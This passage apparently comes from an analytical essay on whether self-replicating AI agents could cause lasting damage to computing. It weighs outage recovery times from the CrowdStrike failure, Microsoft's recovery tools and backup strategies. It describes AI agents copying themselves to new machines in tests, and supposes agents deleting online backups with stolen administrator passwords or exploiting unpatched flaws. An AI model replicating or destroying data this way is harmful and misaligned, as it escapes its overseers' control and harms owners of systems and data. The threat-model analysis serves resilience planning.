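Microsoft released a tool on the second day for starting a broken computer from a USB drive, according to SecurityWeek. Staff needed a working Windows computer to prepare the drive, but one working computer could help repair many others. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22. The number of copies of its Windows program online was over 97% of the pre-update number after nearly six days, and about 99% after 11 days. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had been repaired may have been lower.

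If people repaired nearly all 8.5 million machines in six days, repairing all the world's Windows computers, at least 100 times as many, would take at least 600 days at the same rate. Essential services should return much sooner, because people would repair the most important computers first and many owners could repair their own.

A replicator could attack machines again after they were repaired, whereas nobody sent out the faulty CrowdStrike file a second time. If a machine takes six days to repair and then works for 30 days before the next attack disables it, one machine in six is out of service at any time. If it works for only one day, six in seven are out of service. Closing the flaw before reconnecting the machine is therefore more important than repairing it quickly. An agent that can look for other flaws would make this harder, because administrators might not know which one to close.

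Microsoft has since added a recovery feature to Windows, described in its *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*. A computer that repeatedly fails to start opens a small recovery system, connects to the internet and looks for a repair. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analysis firm, notes that this works only after Microsoft has published a repair, that it cannot return the computer to an earlier state, and that staff will probably still have to deal with encrypted machines one by one. The feature would have suited the CrowdStrike failure, which left the internet working, but it would do little during an outbreak that filled the network, because the repair might not get through, as on the ARPANET in 1980. Staff could still use a USB drive prepared beforehand.

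Offline backups protect data in the same way, but only if somebody made them before the damage began. If an organisation keeps backups for 30 days and a replicator lies dormant for 45 days before destroying files, every backup will contain the replicator. The data in them is still good, so staff can reinstall programs from clean disks and copy back only the documents.

Slow, unnoticed damage is worse. If the replicator had instead altered one record in 1,000 every day for those 45 days, about 1.5% of the records in even the oldest backup would be wrong, and there might be no way to tell which ones. An organisation that also kept one backup from each year could recover most of them.

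### How the argument fares for each outcome

The argument is strong for temporary disruption. Worms have caused it several times, and CrowdStrike's file caused it by affecting less than 1% of Windows machines, so the fourth and fifth premises need to hold only locally and for a few days. The first premise is the weakest for AI agents. They have copied themselves to new machines only in tests, usually on targets made easy to attack, and each copy needs either scarce graphics processors or continued access to a company's model.

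**Permanent loss of data.** The argument is also strong for individual owners and some organisations, because replicators and agents have already destroyed files that had no other copy. It is much weaker for most of the world's important data. The fourth premise is the weakest, since one disconnected copy is enough to save the data, as happened at Maersk. An agent with an administrator's passwords could delete every online backup, so this protection depends on how many organisations keep an offline one.

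The argument that replicating agents could permanently destroy the computing base is weak, mainly because of its fifth premise. People can usually get an erased computer working again, even after an attack like CIH's. Once most machines had stopped, the copies on them would have stopped too, so people could start again from clean software with far fewer attackers. The loss could become permanent if the outage lasted so long that power stations, chip factories and the people who run them could no longer rebuild. That would require failures well beyond the computers, and in 2024 most computers, phones and power supplies kept working while staff repaired the rest.
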